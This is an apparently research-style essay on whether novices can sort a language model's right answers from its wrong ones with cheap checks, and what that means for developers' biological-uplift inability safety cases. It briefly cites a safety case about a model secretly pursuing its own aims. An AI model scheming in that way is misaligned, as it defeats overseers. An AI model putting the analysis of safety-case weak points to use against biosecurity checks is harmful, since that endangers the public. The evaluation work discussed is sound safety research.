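If models made success 1.42 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, they would make success on all three 2.9 times as likely (1.42³). The same analysis estimated only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One reason may be that the tasks are not independent, because a skilful person tends to succeed at several. The 1.42 is also an estimate for a hypothetical new task, not for the three that people did. So the trial gives no clear sign that small gains multiply over a long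 job, though it was too small to rule this out.

Success in the laboratory is a poor measure of filtering because it also depends on technique. Suppose a person has the right instructions 60% of the time and, independently, the technique to carry them out 10% of the time. She would succeed 6% of the time. A perfect check on the instructions would raise that only to 10%, or from about five people to eight in a group of 77. A trial of this size would usually miss that difference.

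In one task, participants had to work out which materials they needed, and the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with models submitted their first requests sooner than those without, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. If their checks had removed most of the models' errors, their requests would probably have been more accurate. They may not have checked the answers, or the models may have made the same mistakes as one another. The researchers did not test either possibility.

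The researchers suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise wrong or incomplete responses, or to decide what to ask next. This is close to premise 3 of the inability argument, but here it is one possible explanation for a disappointing result. They also suggest that participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have, and that practical skills may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

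Using the models more did not clearly help either. On the one task where the researchers could examine this, heavier users had 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. That interval is too wide to show whether asking extra questions, including repeated ones, helped.

Participants seemed to learn about the models' limits. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. A failed experiment gives people feedback they don't get from reading an answer on a screen. But unlike a majority vote, it doesn't point to the wrong answer, and the experiment may have failed because of the person's technique.

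### Generalists and specialists with the same model

Novices in both studies may have done poorly because they didn't know how to use the models. An exercise in the June 2026 system card largely removes that problem. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with PhD-level training with an expert in using language models, and gave the pairs 16 hours to design a defence against a plant disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts in relevant areas, and the other three were general microbiologists.

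Independent experts graded the plans. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI. Anthropic concludes that access to Mythos 5 seems to have "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge", and calls the exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might reach the CB-2 threshold.

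The result is weaker than it sounds because only six teams took part. If the teams were ranked at random, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Anthropic also doesn't describe any teams working without the model, so we can't tell whether the specialists would have won without it. The partners who operated the model may also have differed in skill.

The grades also reflect how good the plans looked to experts, since nobody carried them out. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* raises a similar objection to Anthropic's later assessment of Mythos 5.1.

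None of the participants was a novice in biology, so the exercise is about specialist knowledge. The generalists could probably spot many basic errors that a layperson would miss, but they still had to decide which of the model's specialist claims to trust. Their partners knew how to question a model from several angles. The generalists' success could mean either that general training and a few simple checks can replace a specialist's judgment, or that the model made few serious errors on this problem, so there was little to filter. Anthropic doesn't report how the teams checked the model's answers.

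Other tests in the same system card suggest that judgement still mattered. In one, five teams, each including a PhD biologist and an experienced user of language models, drew up plans with Mythos 5, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. In the chemistry tests, people with more expertise got more out of the model. Testers there found that it presented sourced and invented figures with equal confidence, and that they could tell them apart only by recalculating the figures themselves.

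Anthropic expects better prompting and software to reduce some of the model's faults, including invented citations. It bases its conclusion about CB-2 mainly on weaknesses that would be harder to fix this way, such as a lack of new ideas and poor strategic judgement. When Mythos 5 went beyond the published literature, participants needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. A novice would find that especially hard because there is no published answer to check against.

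## What must an inability argument show once such checks are counted?

The biology studies did not record which wrong answers novices accepted, so they can't confirm or refute premise 3, the claim that sorting a model's right answers from its wrong ones takes expertise. The claim is also too vague to test. Novices can do some sorting with votes, second models and published sources, and what matters is whether they can do enough. A testable version would be:

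*Novices using the best available cheap checks still accept too many wrong answers to complete the task.*

A developer who relies on this premise has to specify the task, the novices and the checks, and say how many wrong answers are too many. Suppose the task has n independent steps that must all be right, and the developer will tolerate a novice finishing it with probability s at most. Precision at each step must then stay below:

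limit = s^(1/n)

For ten steps and a 5% chance of success, the limit is 74%. The homeowner's check reached 80%, which would let her finish such a job 11% of the time, so the revised premise would be false for her. With twenty steps the limit rises to 86%, so the premise can still be true with better checks if the task is longer. The limit is lower if she can see that a step has failed and try again.

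A trial would support the premise if novices knew the checks and had good reason to use them, but their precision still stayed below the limit, with the whole confidence interval below it. Any low-effort procedure that raised precision above the limit would refute the premise, even if few people would think of it, because the premise is about the best available checks.

A trial that finds no significant difference between novices with and without a model may still have missed an effect large enough to matter. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then test whether the data rule out an effect that large. The eight-week laboratory trial could not rule out a doubling of success, since its interval for a typical task reached 2.62 times.

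Some developers may prefer to keep the simpler claim that only experts can sort the answers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, accept simplifications in a safety case if its writers identify them and show that they are "true enough" for the decision. The experts-only claim is true enough if precision with the checks stays below the limit, so a developer who keeps it still has to measure that precision.

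Premise 3 is also only one of four premises. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how to put a probability on each basic claim in a safety case. A developer who is 90% confident in each premise, and treats them as independent, can be only 66% confident that all four hold.

### The typical user or the most careful one?

An average over ordinary users can hide the few who are most likely to succeed. Suppose 5% of users apply the homeowner's check at every step of the ten-step job, and the rest accept whatever the model tells them. The careful users finish 11% of the time and the others 0.6%, for an average of 1.1%. The careful 5% account for almost half of the successes, but a trial with 100 typical participants would probably produce one success or none.

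Vaccaro and colleagues point out that research on misuse has to consider determined bad actors, whereas research on helpful uses of AI usually looks at average improvements. But *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Critics can always imagine a more careful user, and no developer could rule out every such user.

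A reasonable compromise is to define the careful user by what she knows rather than how well she performs. Selecting the best performers after a trial would mistake some luck for skill. Telling someone to repeat a question or ask a second model takes only minutes, so a developer has little reason to assume that a motivated person won't do it. It is less certain that she will keep doing it throughout a long job, but a trial can measure that. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which participants were trained to use models, and still cautions against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

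### Does physical skill protect anyway?

A developer might concede that novices can pick out the right answers but argue that they lack the manual skill needed to carry them out. Google DeepMind has made a similarly structured argument about a different danger, that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model might secretly pursue its own aims. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind argues that the model would need both great stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that it lacks at least one of them.

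Some evidence supports this. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that AI helps researchers less in the laboratory. The skills in question are tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words. Ho and Berg identify somatic tacit knowledge, the kind people gain by working with their hands, as a serious gap in written tests. But they think sceptics may overstate its importance, since expert virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles.

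Experiments with novices give mixed evidence. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures. Claude gave no visible advantage, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. In the eight-week trial, more than half of the internet-only group completed a task that researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, though hardly anyone completed all three core tasks.

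A reanalysis of that trial suggests that manual skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the task in which participants had to choose their own materials. Sixty people with models had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task, which made technique look like the main obstacle.

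However, many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to the participants' notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four others used the wrong method. Of the 29 people left with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. People who planned well may also have been better with their hands, so 41% may overestimate how often the others would have succeeded with a workable plan.

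These figures support the revised premise for models from mid-2025. More than half of the 60 people began their last attempt with a plan that could not work, even though they had weeks to check it and several models to ask. Some of the mistakes may have been their own, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice. The same figures weaken the claim that poor technique would have stopped these people anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so the result may not hold for current models.

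Better answers raise the chance of success by the same factor even when the task also requires a skill that few people have. In the ten-step example, the homeowner's check raises the chance of having every answer right from 0.6% to 11%. If she also needs a manual skill that one person in ten has, her overall chance rises from 0.06% to 1.1%. The absolute chance is smaller, but success still becomes about 18 times as likely. A developer can therefore cite lack of skill to support a promise to keep the absolute chance low, but not a promise that the model adds little to it.

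### Can a vote settle an open-ended plan?

Most of the experiments on voting used questions with short answers. A plan consists of many choices that depend on one another, and voting on each choice separately can produce a plan that makes no sense.

Suppose the homeowner wants to heat an old house, and a heat pump will keep it warm only with larger radiators or better insulation. One reply recommends a heat pump and larger radiators, another recommends a heat pump and insulation, and a third recommends keeping the boiler and making no other changes. If she follows the majority on each item, the heat pump wins by two votes to one, and larger radiators and insulation each lose by two to one. She then installs a heat pump without either upgrade, which none of the replies recommended and which won't keep the house warm.

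She could vote on complete plans instead, but ten choices with two options each allow 1,024 plans, so few replies will match exactly. She could also ask several models to pick the best complete plan, which avoids impossible combinations but depends on the models' judgement.

That judgement still looks weak in laboratory research. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, withheld what the laboratory did next, and asked for the next step. They checked each proposal against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria that reflected the laboratory's decision. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

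A one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge. Other samples or models might therefore raise the missing point without an expert's help, but a novice would still have to recognise which suggestion mattered. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the results can't show whether voting or cross-checking would help. The laboratory's decision may not have been the only good one, so the scores could be too harsh.

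The inability argument is probably stronger for open-ended plans than for short factual questions. Developers can't assume this, however, because an evaluator could score several samples against the same criteria and find out which failures persist.

### When a novice can simply defer

If a model is accurate enough, a novice can accept all its answers. On the ten-step job with a limit of 74%, a model that is right 75% of the time would let her finish 5.6% of the time without any checks. The inability argument would then fail even if novices could not tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer should therefore compare the model's base accuracy with the limit before considering any checks.

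The homeowner's ability to spot wrong answers still affects how often she succeeds. When 90% of the AI's answers are correct, her check raises her chance of finishing from 35% to 66%. When 99% are correct, her chance is 90% if she accepts every answer, 96% with her check and 99% with an expert's judgement, so better judgement adds little.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio that shows whether people improve on the model. It divides the score of people using the model by the score of the people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. The scores in *LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks* give a ratio of 0.51 for the molecular biology test and 0.70 for LAB-Bench, but 1.3 for the small sample of Humanity's Last Exam questions.

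Average accuracy can make deferring to a model look more reliable than it is. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on nine steps and 10% of the time on the tenth. Its average is 90%, but a novice who defers to it finishes only 9% of the time, compared with 35% if the model were 90% accurate on every step. A developer could therefore base an inability argument on one essential step at which the model usually fails. The argument would need evidence that the step has no substitute and that the checks don't catch the model's errors.

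### What evaluators can measure without novices

Evaluators can gather much of the evidence for or against the revised premise without human participants. If they already have questions with known answers, they can sample each model several times and report accuracy for single answers, after a majority vote, and after comparison with a second model.

The evaluator should also report precision at several levels of coverage. In the earlier risk-coverage example, a chatbot's answers were right 60% of the time overall, below the 74% limit. But precision was 84% for the 50 answers with the highest scores and 95% for the top 20. A developer who reported only the 60% would miss that the homeowner could pick out a large group of answers whose precision exceeds the limit. How much this helps her depends on whether she can get an acceptable answer at every step by asking again or taking another route.

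Some errors will pass every check. Evaluators have to count them by running all the checks on the same questions, because the checks tend to miss the same errors. If voting lets through 40% of wrong answers and a second model lets through 30%, then 12% would pass both if the two checks missed errors independently. The true share will be higher if other models also make the errors that the first model repeats.

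*JuryProbe* (2026) measures this overlap for a panel of models that judge claims without looking anything up. It counts how often all the judges accept a claim containing a planted error, then compares that rate with the rate in shuffled data. For example, if three judges each accept 30% of the false claims independently, all three will accept about 2.7%. A rate of 15% would show that they share blind spots and that the claims they judge need checking against sources instead. The result applies to the panel as a whole rather than to any particular claim, and a panel that catches one kind of planted error may still miss errors that occur naturally.

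Surviving errors set a ceiling on what the checks can do. If a share v of questions has such an error, a novice who gets everything else right can finish n independent steps with probability:

(1 − v)^n

In the two-model example with overlapping errors, the models shared a wrong answer on 12 questions in 100, so the ceiling for ten steps is 28%. At 3 in 100, the ceiling is 74%. For surviving errors alone to keep the ceiling below 5%, a developer would have to find them on more than a quarter of the questions.

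### A trial on harmless tasks

Only a trial with people can show whether novices use the checks properly and accept the results. Researchers could run one on household repairs, consumer law and information for patients, using questions with settled answers that aren't available online. They would collect a model's answers in advance, so that every group judged the same ones, and keep its natural mistakes instead of planting errors. The trial would have four arms:

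1. Novices with a model, who accept or reject each answer however they like.
2. Novices with the same model, after the researchers have taught them the four checks.
3. A program that applies the checks and accepts or rejects answers by a fixed rule, with no novice involved.
4. Experts with the same model.

For each arm, the researchers would record what share of the right answers participants accepted and what share of the wrong ones. A single accuracy score could make a group that had only become more suspicious look as if it had learned to judge answers. Participants would earn more for correct decisions and could look things up, since people with a dangerous goal would presumably make an effort.

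| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Experts and untaught novices | The discernment gap |
| Taught and untaught novices | What knowing the checks adds |
| The program and the model's unfiltered answers | What the checks achieve by themselves |
| Taught novices and the program | What novices add or lose by applying the checks themselves and overruling them |
| Experts and the program | How much of an expert's judgement the checks can't replace |

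The untaught novices should get an equally long lesson on something else, such as writing clear questions, because otherwise the extra attention could explain part of the difference. In a second stage, participants would write their own questions and complete tasks of about ten steps. Comparing the two stages would separate errors of judgement from losses due to badly asked questions, which were large in the medical study by Bean and colleagues.

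Vaccaro and colleagues recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose untaught novices accept 60% of wrong answers, and researchers want to detect a fall to 50%. If all judgements were independent, each group would need about 640 judgements of wrong answers. But they aren't independent, because a trusting person tends to accept many wrong answers. If each person judges 20 wrong answers, and any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs 2.9 times as many judgements (1 + 19 × 0.1), or 93 people.

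The revised premise would pass only if both the taught novices and the program stayed below the limit. It would fail even if only the program exceeded the limit, because a novice could run the program and copy its answers. If the taught novices did worse than the program, they were probably overruling its good results.

These four arms measure discernment but not uplift. Measuring uplift would require a fifth arm of novices with web search and no model, which corresponds to the "human alone" condition that Vaccaro and colleagues consider essential.

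Results on boilers may not carry over to other fields. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first showing that performance on harmless tasks predicts performance on other, similar tasks. They give an R² above 0.25 as an example of a sufficient result. That is a low bar for a safety decision, since nearly three-quarters of the variation in performance on the other tasks could remain unexplained.

### What current evaluations include and omit

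Recent evaluations include several parts of such a trial. In the planning trials that Anthropic described in 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan, with or without Claude, and experts graded the plans and counted critical failures. A critical failure in a finished plan is an error that the participant failed to filter out, so the count is close to the measure that the revised premise requires. But it doesn't show how many errors participants caught, how many right answers they discarded, or whether they used any checks.

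In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set out criteria for trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They define who counts as a non-expert, set thresholds in advance, and have experts grade plans without knowing which group wrote them. Their non-experts need at least one relevant college course in three of the four fields, so they know slightly more than a novice in the sense used here. The main scores cover the accuracy, completeness and likely success of the finished plan, averaged over each group. A reader can't tell from such scores whether a user filtered out the model's errors or the model made none.

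Gupta and colleagues also distinguish using a model to create a plan from using it to improve an existing plan. This distinction is useful because revision gives people a chance to catch mistakes. One group plans without the model on the first day and revises with it on the second. But no group revises without the model, so some of the improvement could come from the extra day.

*LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks* comes closest to testing cross-checks, because participants could compare several models and the researchers looked for signs of verification. But the standalone models answered from a single prompt, without voting, and the researchers left the question of whether groups of models can evaluate one another's answers to future work.

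In a 2025 review of eight companies, Ho and Berg found that four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about whether they tested for biological risks. They also found few results for one company's model on another company's private tests, so outsiders can't tell how far the models' errors overlap on those questions. Ho and Berg also question a threshold Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, a fivefold improvement on an internet-only score of 25%. That would require a score of 125%, and Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%.

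Developers continue to test models without users. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine laboratory tasks meant to capture more of the ambiguity of real experiments. The tasks measure how well an agent interprets the data, not whether a person would notice its mistakes. Adding the checks to such a test would take little more than running it several times with more than one model, storing the answers, and counting which errors recur.
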